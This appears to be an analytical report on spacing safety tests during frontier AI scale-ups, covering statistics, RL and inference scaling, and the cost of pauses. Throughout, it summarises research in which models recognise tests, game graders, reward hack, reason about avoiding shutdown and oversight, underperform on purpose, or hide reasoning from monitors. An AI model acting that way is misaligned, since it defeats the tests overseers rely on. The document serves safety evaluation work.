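A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. If it recognises the test in a fraction q of the n runs, only the remaining runs are informative, and the 95% upper limit on its rate of scheming in real use becomes 3/(n(1 − q)).

| Share of tests recognised (q) | Limit after 30,000 runs without a case | Runs needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
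|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 60,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 3 million |

At $100 each, the test runs in the last row would cost $300 million, most of the price of the training run itself. Testers also don't know q. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. Yet Transformer reported that Apollo Research found the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. It may have noticed less often, or noticed without writing it down.

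Models are likely to get better at recognizing tests as their general ability grows, and this recognition can rise even within one reinforcement learning run. Results from the last intermediate models should be the most relevant, because those models are closest to the product, but these results are also the hardest to trust. METR warns that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

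A trend across closely spaced models also helps. If a fault becomes more common over four models and then disappears in the fifth, although nobody changed the training to remove it, testers have reason to be suspicious.

Testers also try to make their tests resemble real use, which is one purpose of deployment simulation. They compare test results with what monitoring finds when the developer's own staff use the model, and they read the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and says it does not train the model on how that reasoning looks, because that could teach it to conceal its intentions. METR still thinks pre-release tests alone cannot show whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring.

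Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* recommends about half a dozen methods for detecting misalignment, some of which examine the model's internals. Researchers could check the methods by building a deliberately misaligned model and seeing whether any of them catches it. The essay also warns against using the same tests too often. Each time a developer finds a warning sign, changes the training and tries again, the developer favours models that pass the tests, whether or not they are safe. A developer with excellent versions of every method might repeat this thousands of times without much harm, but a handful of repeats could be too many if only two or three methods are available.

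This pressure arises when the developer retrains in response to test results, not from testing more intermediate models by itself. Small steps give the developer more occasions to retrain this way. As one precaution, the developer could reserve some tests for a final check and never use their results to adjust the training.

### Staff, outside evaluators and days

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish mostly automated comparisons with earlier models within days. Deeper assessments, which add manual tests, technical analysis and expert review, take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. At two weeks per model, five intermediate models would occupy an assessment team for ten weeks.

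Testing takes staff time even when the computation is fast. Kapoor and colleagues cut the running time of their evaluations from weeks to hours by using hundreds of machines in parallel, but before they built shared software for setting up benchmarks, a single one could take someone a week. They also had to discard one agent program's results because they discovered, after paying for the runs, that it contained examples from the benchmark it was being tested on. Frequent testing leaves the same staff less time to improve the process, and Anthropic found that a three-month testing cycle crowded out work on better tests.

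Commercial pressure can shorten the time available for testing. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Financial Times relied on accounts from eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025), not on published schedules.

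Outside evaluators have had similarly short and uneven access. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. It had four weeks with GPT-5 later that year, but did not assess the model's alignment. When METR tested the earlier o1-preview, it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in June 2026, at the US government's request, and planned a general release in the following weeks. Such a preview can give testers more time before general release.

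An outside group that needed four weeks per model would spend 20 weeks on the five intermediate models and would have to arrange confidential access to each one. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Cheap tests at every step, full assessment when a result moves

The usual way to save staff time is to run automatic tests on every model and reserve the full assessment for those whose scores depart from the trend in either direction.

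Suppose the automatic tests take the team two working days and a full assessment, including those tests, takes ten. Fully assessing all five intermediate models at r = 2 would take 50 days. If only two of them needed a full assessment and the other three got just the automatic tests, the total would fall to 26 days. The saving grows as the steps get smaller. At r = 1.41 there are eleven intermediate models, and testing them all, with full assessments for two, would take 38 days. That is still less than the 50 days needed to fully assess all five at r = 2.

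False alarms can use up much of this saving. If each of the 16 tests in DeepMind's suite had a 5% chance of showing a change by luck, at least one would do so at 56% of stops. Repeating those tests with fresh attempts would cut this to about 4%. Making more attempts from the start would also help, because with 50 per model, even a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40% is barely distinguishable from chance. Computing is cheap enough for a developer to do both, so its experts should rarely have to investigate a chance result.

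The more serious risk is that scores on the automatic tests stay the same when a model's capabilities have changed in an important way. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers can't yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will affect real-world ability. A model may also recognise automatic tests more easily than an expert's improvised ones. If the automatic tests respond to 70% of important changes and a full assessment catches 80% of those it examines, the two together catch 56%, compared with 80% if the developer fully assesses every model.

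Many developers therefore also run a full assessment after a set gain in performance or a set length of time, whatever the cheap tests show. For scheming, it makes sense to schedule one early in the scale-up. An early model is less likely to recognise the tests, and if a later model appears to have no faults, testers can compare it with a detailed record of the early model's faults.

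## Steps when gains come from reinforcement learning and inference compute

A developer can space its tests evenly only if it can tell how much each new model has improved on the last. The size of the pre-training run was a reasonable guide when nearly all training compute went into pre-training. It is now a poor guide because developers get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning and from letting the finished model compute for longer when it answers.

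### A more capable model from a smaller training run

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Then developers found ways to train reasoning models, and extra post-training became far more productive.

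Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer match an older model with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gets the same performance by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. Under a rule that required testing only when training compute doubled, OpenAI would not have had to test GPT-5.

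Total training compute also understates growth in reinforcement learning while reinforcement learning's share is small. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for reinforcement learning. If it multiplies the reinforcement learning compute by 64 and keeps pre-training the same, the total rises from 101 to 164, a factor of 1.6. The 64-fold increase therefore less than doubles total training compute. A second 64-fold increase would multiply the total by nearly 26.

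Real ratios have been in this range. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. At R1-Zero's ratio, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would raise total training compute by only about a third.

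In the first reasoning models, much of the gain came from using more compute at inference. Reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training them. It somewhat improved answers of a given length, but its larger effect was to teach the models to make good use of much longer chains of thought, about 30 times as long in one comparison. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so these readings are approximate. They suggest that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the score about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

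### Checkpoints that already act as agents

Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights after each batch of problems it attempts. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights after some number of updates. By this stage the model can usually follow instructions and use tools, so testers can give it a long task immediately. Unlike a pre-training checkpoint, it needs no cooldown or post-training first, so each stop takes little more compute or time than the tests themselves.

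Compute can grow 64-fold within a single run. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters for 7,400 updates. If every update takes the same compute, the total used grows 64-fold between about update 116 and the end of the run. To test at every doubling, a developer would pause at roughly updates 230, 460, 925, 1,850 and 3,700.

Very frequent tests still add many attempts to a run. The study measured progress every 100 updates by having the model attempt 1,000 problems 16 times each. Training in its basic set-up used 76,800 attempts over the same interval, so the tests added about a fifth. Five tests of that size in a run of 7,400 updates would add less than 2%.

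### The scaling curve and the distance between tests

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how performance rises with reinforcement learning compute. They describe it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours. R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the share approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because including them made the fits less stable.

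A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. Based on three repeats of one experiment, the margin of error on the curve's ceiling is about 0.02.

The formula also implies a limit on how much a model can improve between two tests. In one comparison, B was 2.01 for the training method that Khatri and colleagues recommend. With B = 2, a step that multiplies compute by r covers at most (r − 1)/(r + 1) of the total gain, and it covers that much when it is centred on C_mid.

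| Step ratio in reinforcement learning compute | Largest share of the total gain in one step |
|---|---|
| 1.41 | 17% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 64 | 97% |

Fourfold steps could therefore miss most of the rise, and a tenfold increase like the one from o1 to o3 could span nearly all of it. A developer that has fitted the curve early in a run could space its tests closely around C_mid and further apart near the ceiling. This spacing makes sense if scheming-relevant capabilities rise with the score, which nobody has established.

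### Whether the curve measures new abilities

The 1,000 problems behind the curve came from the same collection of mathematics problems as the training set, though the model had not trained on them. The curve therefore shows how well a model does on the kind of task it is trained on. Khatri and colleagues found that scores on these problems generally rose along with results on separate tests. But in runs with small batches, results on the separate tests stopped improving while the scores kept rising. The study leaves multi-turn agent tasks to future research.

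In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such curves predict abilities outside the training set. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and a second on mathematics and some code. They fitted the curve to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute. The curve predicted results well for mathematics but unreliably for coding and planning. A developer can thus predict about one step ahead at r = 2, mainly for the skills it is training.

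The score on the training problems is an even worse guide. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that this score can rise while accuracy falls, because the model has learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking). The score also lags behind real ability by about 50 to 100 updates, so a developer that waited for it to jump before testing would often test late.

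Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. If it mostly makes rare behaviour common, a developer could preview a later checkpoint's abilities by sampling an earlier one many times. Cheng and colleagues found that on BoxNet, a reasoning task, the base Qwen model solved 3.8% of problems in one attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 9.9% and 51%. Testers who had sampled the base model heavily would have found the ability well before it became common.

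More often, especially in mathematics, training raised success on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. Over 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be absent from 16 answers 44% of the time.

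Heavy sampling is therefore a useful but incomplete preview. It is also harder to use for scheming than for puzzles, because no simple program can check each answer for scheming.

### Behaviour tracked across a run

The best-documented case is the training of OpenAI's o3. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that between an early and a late checkpoint, the share of samples in which the model mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The reinforcement learning between these checkpoints was meant to improve capabilities. It came before any safety training and did not use alignment tests.

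In March 2026, OpenAI re-examined this run for what it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about scoring or monitoring that the task description doesn't mention. Metagaming rose on tests of both alignment and capabilities, and newer runs have shown a similar rise. It also increased in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

In one test that OpenAI examined closely, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but showed no significant net change. Counting those actions alone would not have revealed that the model's vocabulary was changing. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" came to refer to oversight, which the researchers noticed only after reading many transcripts. Such a shift is easier to follow across successive checkpoints than to work out from the last one.

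If testers discard the samples in which a model mentions the test, the rise in such samples from 2% to 20.6% increases the upper limit they can put on the rate of scheming by only about 23%. But Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, asks how far anyone can trust the other 80%, as a model may recognise a test without writing it down. There is evidence that recognition affects behaviour, because covert behaviour increased when researchers removed reasoning about being tested from transcripts and decreased when they inserted it.

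The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* re-examines the published examples and expresses doubt that they show metagaming.

An experiment that changes a model's beliefs depends less on interpreting transcripts. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each o3 checkpoint on invented documents. They trained one copy on claims that the automated grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on claims of the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

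| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early one's on what it believed the grader wanted. Reading transcripts alone would have given little warning of this, because on a related set of tests the two checkpoints reasoned openly about graders at nearly the same rate, in 30% to 32% of cases. The method takes little enough compute to repeat, since each copy trains on only about 20 million tokens. But the strength of the trend varied between tests, and the documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than that checkpoint had before fine-tuning.

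Højmark and colleagues also describe signs that Anthropic's models think about graders without saying so. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the task did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training.

A behaviour can also rise and then fall during training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model on 76 tasks. They measured the share of answers that contained reasoning about topics such as avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share was 25% after fine-tuning on examples, rose to 38% after preference training and 46% at update 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell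 to 12% by the end.

A comparison of the first and last checkpoints would have shown only an improvement. Tests at fourfold steps, at updates 50, 200 and 800, would have shown 38%, 46% and 22%. The exact peak may be due to chance, since the checkpoints on either side of it scored 34% and 38%, and a second judging model agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak. The later fall is statistically more secure, but the limit on answer length could also explain it. Alparslan and colleagues cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, whereas the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged over 10,000 during reinforcement learning, so later checkpoints may often have been cut off before they reached the reasoning in question.

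The training stages before reinforcement learning are also worth watching. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for signs that Olmo 3 recognised tests. In the 32-billion-parameter version, a judging model found at least a weak sign in 0.9% of the base model's answers, 3.4% after fine-tuning on examples, 3.8% after preference training and 6.1% after reinforcement learning. Inside the model, the difference between tests and ordinary conversations changed mainly during fine-tuning and then stayed much the same, so a developer that began testing only when reinforcement learning started would have missed that change.

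Højmark and colleagues summarise a line of work, including Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking, in which training models on overt reward hacking made them misbehave more often on prompts unlike those in training. OpenAI ran some of the same evaluations on the o3 checkpoints and found no misaligned behaviour. The two results are compatible because successful reward hacking was very rare in the o3 run. They suggest that a developer should test more often when the rate of reward hacking starts to rise.

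Later training can change all of these results. In a test of whether the model would falsify logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the late o3 checkpoint to 0.7% in the released model, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model became better motivated or stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In a test of deliberate underperformance, both measures rose after the late checkpoint, and misaligned actions went from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI has also seen reasoning about reward increase when capabilities training followed safety training, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*. A developer that alternates between the two kinds of training therefore needs to test the model after each.

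### Taking a step without changing the weights

More reasoning tokens, better tools or many copies running in parallel can make a finished model more capable. By rough estimates, using 1,000 times more inference compute improves a model about as much as using 100 times more training compute. If that relationship holds at every scale, 10 times more inference compute is equivalent to just over two doublings of training compute, and 512 times more is equivalent to the whole 64-fold scale-up. A company that adds a slower, more thorough setting to an existing product may therefore be taking a large step without training anything.

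Testers can prepare for this by running the model on the same tasks at several compute budgets and extending the trend. In o1's mathematics results, the success rate rose from 20% to 80% over a 100-fold increase in compute, which is fairly typical of reasoning tests. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 0.25 to 4, or by a factor of four for each tenfold increase. The table applies the same factor to lower starting success rates.

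| Success at the usual budget | At 10 times the budget | At 100 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |

Google DeepMind's situational-awareness tests have a 20% pass mark. On this trend, a model that succeeded 5% of the time at the usual budget would be just below that mark at ten times the budget and well above it at 100 times.

Extrapolating from smaller budgets can replace a test at the largest one, but the margin of error grows quickly. *What Broke & Why* gives a margin of about 10 percentage points for a success rate near 50% measured on 100 tasks. If a model scores exactly 20% at the usual budget and 50%, give or take 10 points, at ten times that budget, the prediction for 100 times the usual budget ranges from 64% to 90%. Performance on some tasks also plateaus, and a model may need further training before it can use a very long train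 of thought. It is safer to run at least a few attempts at the largest budget that users will have.

Repeating tests of ability at larger budgets is affordable. The automatic tests in DeepMind's suite would cost $2,100 at the usual budget and, if cost rises in proportion to the budget, $21,000 at ten times that budget and $210,000 at 100 times. Running them at all three budgets on the five intermediate models from the 64-fold example would cost about $1.2 million, or 0.3% of a $390 million training run.

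Tests for rare behaviour are much more expensive to scale up. The 30,000 long runs needed to rule out scheming at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost $3 million at the usual budget, $30 million at ten times that budget and $300 million at 100 times. A developer would have to do most of these runs at the usual budget and use larger budgets to look for new abilities. How it spends the budget also affects how long a test takes. A four-hour run takes about 17 days if the model reasons 100 times longer, but still four hours if 100 copies work in parallel.

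Parallel attempts probably help a model less with scheming than with puzzles. On BoxNet, a model gets credit if any one of its 1,024 attempts is right. A model that tried to disable its monitoring 1,024 times would risk exposure each time it failed. Longer reasoning doesn't add this risk if nobody reads it, so testers should vary the length of reasoning separately from the number of attempts.

A larger inference budget may also affect how a model tends to behave. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models exploited flaws in a task at different levels of reasoning effort, and compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning. A developer could make the same comparisons with its scheming tests. It could then cap the inference budget in its own product at a level it had tested, but it could not enforce a cap after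 releasing the weights.

### Which unit to use for a step

No single unit covers pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference.

| Unit | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | The developer knows it in advance | Leaves out better methods and everything after training |
| Effective compute | Allows for better methods | The conversion differs from task to task |
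| Reinforcement learning compute | Can set stops within a run | The same amount brings very different gains |
| Capability index | Includes gains from any source | Can hide a jump in one ability |
| Task length | Relates to real work | Wide margins of error and too few long tasks |

Effective compute was easiest to define when lower loss meant a better model at nearly everything, but reinforcement learning weakens that link. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved mathematics in both model families tested, but on many other tasks it helped one family and harmed the other. The same training can therefore raise a model's effective compute on one benchmark and lower it on another.

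Reinforcement learning compute is easy to count, but methods differ greatly in how much they gain from it. With one common method, Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by computing the model's last layer more precisely. Llama-4 Scout surpassed their eight-billion-parameter model with one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Reinforcement learning compute is therefore most useful as a unit within a single run, where the method and the base model stay the same.

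A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, so it would show the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 that training compute did not show. But the index can stay on trend while one ability, such as acting unnoticed, improves sharply. The score also depends on the inference budget in the tests, and a model can lower its score by underperforming on purpose. Measuring the length of tasks a model can complete has similar problems, and how cheating is scored can affect the estimate more than real differences between models do. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring of cheating changed METR's estimate by more than four doublings.

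A developer can plan steps in units of compute, which it can know before training, and use a capability index to check whether each step turned out as intended. A sensible rule would be to stop at every doubling of effective compute in pre-training and every doubling of reinforcement learning compute within a run, and to add a stop whenever the index rises by more than a normal step. New inference settings would need their own test before release.

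A developer can use an index to detect an oversized step only after taking it. In reinforcement learning, a developer that has saved checkpoints during the run can then examine the step in smaller parts fairly easily, by testing the intermediate checkpoints without any further training. If the Olmo team had seen only the first and last results on the 76 tasks, it could still have found the rise in the middle by testing its saved checkpoints.

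## How much calendar time small steps add

Testing an intermediate model adds almost no calendar time if the developer keeps training meanwhile, but it adds the whole testing period if the developer waits for every result before starting the next run. In the 64-fold example, waiting adds months, and in the extreme case more than two years.

### A schedule for the 64-fold scale-up

The schedule below is simple arithmetic, not a published forecast. Suppose that post-training an intermediate model takes p weeks, testing it takes t weeks, and further training continues during o of those weeks. The stop then delays progress by

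d = p + t − o

weeks. If effective compute would otherwise grow by a factor of g each year, a G-fold scale-up with n − 1 extra models takes

T = 52 × ln G / ln g + (n − 1) × d

weeks. Epoch AI puts the growth in training compute of the largest models at fivefold a year. At that rate the 64-fold example takes 134 weeks without any holds. The table shows what holds add when nothing overlaps, so that d is the full length of the hold.

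| Step ratio r | Weeks of growth per step | Extra stops | Added by 4-week holds | Added by 12-week holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67 | 1 | 4 weeks (3%) | 12 weeks (9%) |
| 4 | 45 | 2 | 8 weeks (6%) | 24 weeks (18%) |
| 2 | 22 | 5 | 20 weeks (15%) | 60 weeks (45%) |
| 1.41 | 11 | 11 | 44 weeks (33%) | 132 weeks (98%) |

If each step doubles compute (r = 2) and is followed by a four-week hold, compute grows about 4.1-fold a year instead of fivefold. If each step multiplies compute by 1.41 (r = 1.41) and is followed by a twelve-week hold, the holds take as long as the growth itself, and compute grows about 2.3-fold a year.

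Four weeks is a fair guess for a routine stop. Post-training the larger Olmo 3 model took 9 days, a deep assessment can take two weeks, and the developer then needs a few days to interpret the results. A twelve-week stop would leave room for another three weeks of reinforcement learning, four weeks of outside evaluation and a week of repairs. Stops will probably get longer towards the end of a scale-up because, as Epoch AI notes, larger models take longer to run in post-training environments.

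There are few real holds to compare this with. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes one at OpenAI. After finding that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A hold of fixed length can therefore end without establishing whether a model is safe, and a developer that insists on finding out can't predict how long it will wait.

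A hold takes the same number of weeks however fast the field is moving, so the percentages in the table would be higher if progress were faster. The fivefold rate leaves out improvements in algorithms and data. If those add a factor of three a year, the 64-fold scale-up takes 80 weeks, and five four-week holds lengthen it by 25%. AI may be shortening the schedule further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. If a doubled pace cut the original 134 weeks to 67, the same holds would add 30%.

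The effect is even larger for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months, though probably not for much more than a year. At that rate, compute would double about every five weeks and grow 64-fold in 31 weeks. Five four-week holds would add 20 weeks, an increase of almost two thirds.

Growth in compute could also slow. Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, expects this because bigger projects take longer to go from first plans to product. At threefold growth a year, the 64-fold scale-up would take 197 weeks, and the five holds would add 10% to that.

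### Testing while training continues

A developer can avoid most of this delay by post-training and testing a cooled-down branch while the main run continues, so that o equals p + t and d is zero. Withholding a finished model from the public while building its successor has the same effect on the schedule. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count such release delays as pacing, because they don't slow the growth of capabilities inside the company.

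When testing fully overlaps with training, the developer loses time only if a test finds a serious problem. Suppose that each of the five tests at r = 2 takes four weeks and has a 10% chance of finding such a problem, which then takes eight weeks to fix. A developer that pauses training for every test loses 20 weeks to the pauses and an expected 4 weeks to repairs. With full overlap, a developer that finds a problem returns to the tested checkpoint, repeats four weeks of training and spends eight weeks on the repair, so the expected loss over the five tests is 6 weeks.

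Overlapping tests with training takes less calendar time than holding training until the tests finish, unless every test fails, because a failed test wastes at most the training that a hold would have postponed anyway. But discarding that training also wastes compute. In a 16-week run that cost as much as GPT-4.5's, discarding four weeks of training would waste about $100 million.

The reason to pause training during the four-week test, then, must be that training would otherwise move past the tested model before the results arrive. Within a single run it may move far past it, because compute grows in proportion to time and the early doublings come quickly. The table shows five branches from a 16-week run, each with a four-week test.

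| Branch taken at | Share of the run's compute at that point | Share when results arrive | Growth during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a week | 3% | 28% | 9-fold |
| Week 1 | 6% | 31% | 5-fold |
| Week 2 | 13% | 38% | 3-fold |
| Week 4 | 25% | 50% | 2-fold |
| Week 8 | 50% | 75% | 1.5-fold |

By the time the first result comes in, the run has already passed the next three stops. A developer that overlaps testing with training at the start of a run therefore doesn't have small steps in any useful sense, because several tests are running at once and each result applies to an earlier version of the model. Fast automatic tests help a great deal. If the first branches got a two-day test instead of a four-week one, the run would grow by 57% during the first test and by less during the others.

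The drift is slower between separate models. At fivefold growth a year, compute rises by 13% during a four-week test and by 45% during a twelve-week one. If the step ratio and the range of visible scheming are both a factor of 2, exactly one test falls in the range, at a random point. There is then an 18% chance that the newest model has already passed H, the level at which it can hide its scheming, by the end of a four-week test, and a 54% chance by the end of a twelve-week one. If it has, the developer still has the warning and can go back to the model that produced it, but has spent some weeks building a system whose scheming it could no longer detect.

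How much that matters depends on what the newer model can do in the meantime. During pre-training, a network only predicts text, so it has little opportunity to act on any aim it might have. During reinforcement learning, it runs commands and uses tools, and once the developer's staff start using it, it may have access to real code and data. As a compromise, a developer could continue pre-training during the tests but wait for the results before starting reinforcement learning on the newer checkpoint or using it internally. The main run would rarely have to stop. For example, if a four-week test of the halfway branch began in week 8 of a 16-week run, it would finish four weeks before the final model was ready for post-training.

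### What the hardware does during a hold

A hold would be very expensive if the chips stood idle. The estimate of $390 million for GPT-4.5's final run implies about $22 million of computing a week. The weekly figure ranges from $10 million to $50 million under Epoch AI's lowest and highest assumptions about the number of chips and their price. Stopping all research would cost much more. Based on press reports of OpenAI's projections, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, or $170 million a week.

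For the whole 64-fold example, suppose that every run lasts as long as the final one and uses chips in proportion to its size. Each hold would then leave the chips reserved for the next model idle. Five four-week holds would waste compute equal to 45% of the final run's, most of it during the last two holds. That is a large amount, though less than half the compute needed to train the five intermediate models separately.

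Developers have other uses for the chips, however. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, suggests using compute freed by slower development to earn revenue by running existing models for customers and to do safety research, parts of which need a lot of compute. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) describes an illustrative developer that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers, with another 7% idle even in normal times because of spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. If a final run takes a tenth of the research compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, a hold would free about 6% of the developer's total compute, enough to increase its capacity for serving customers by a third.

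The developer might not be able to sell a third more capacity for only four weeks, because new customers would expect the service to continue after training resumed. A short gap is better suited to work that can wait, such as processing large batches of documents, and to research experiments, which usually have a queue.

What a developer does with the compute it frees during a hold also affects how much the added time improves safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it delays the capability and the better services it brings. Taking compute from customers does not change those dates. In the baseline, moving customers' compute to safety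 research early lowers an assumed 75% probability of catastrophe to 51%, within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cut capability research. These figures depend on assumptions about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If they are roughly right, a developer that sells all its freed capacity during a hold gives up much of the safety benefit.

If researchers run experiments during the hold and improve their algorithms, the next run will have more effective compute than planned for the same number of operations. With threefold algorithmic progress a year, a four-week hold would turn a planned doubling of effective compute into an increase of about 2.2-fold. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate data in advance even under a full pause on frontier training, then use it once the pause ended. To keep its steps small, a developer has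 to count these gains and make the next run smaller to match.

### How much of the delay is recovered

So far we have assumed that each week of holding delays every later model by a week, which is too pessimistic if new chips keep arriving during the hold. Dean projected that the leading company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027, or 10% every four weeks. With 10% more chips, a 17-week run takes about a week and a half less, so a four-week hold would delay the next model by only about two and a half weeks.

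At larger steps, the hold might add no calendar time. If compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles in 22 weeks. If a training run takes 17 weeks and the developer then has to wait for enough new chips to begin the next one, a four-week test fits within the five spare weeks. At r = 1.41, each step has only 11 weeks, which leaves no slack. This applies only if hardware alone limits the pace. A developer that could have used the five weeks to start a slightly smaller run has still lost something by waiting.

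AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* examines the same issue for government limits on training compute. Progress speeds up after a limit only if the limit ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up with where they would have been. A hold is meant to end, so the first condition is easy to meet. Developers would usually catch up by making the next run bigger, but a developer taking small steps has promised not to do that. It can still recover time by training the next model faster.

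Equal holds at every stop are probably a poor use of 20 weeks, because developers can recover part of an early delay and an early model is unlikely to be dangerous. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pausing and restarting before the critical period may not add time within that period, and perhaps may even reduce it. It favours measures that a developer or regulator can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. In the 64-fold example, holds of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 weeks would also total 20 weeks, but would put most of that time at the last stop before the final model.

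### Waiting periods and the AI Futures Project's estimates

Under a waiting period, training continues, but the developer must wait a fixed time before using its newest model to help build the next one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls this a deployment lag. With a lag of X months, the AI that helps with research is always at least X months old, or no more capable than the models of X months ago.

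*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project on 1 December 2026, estimates the effects of such lags. It responds to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days and committed Anthropic to waiting 14.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
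|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

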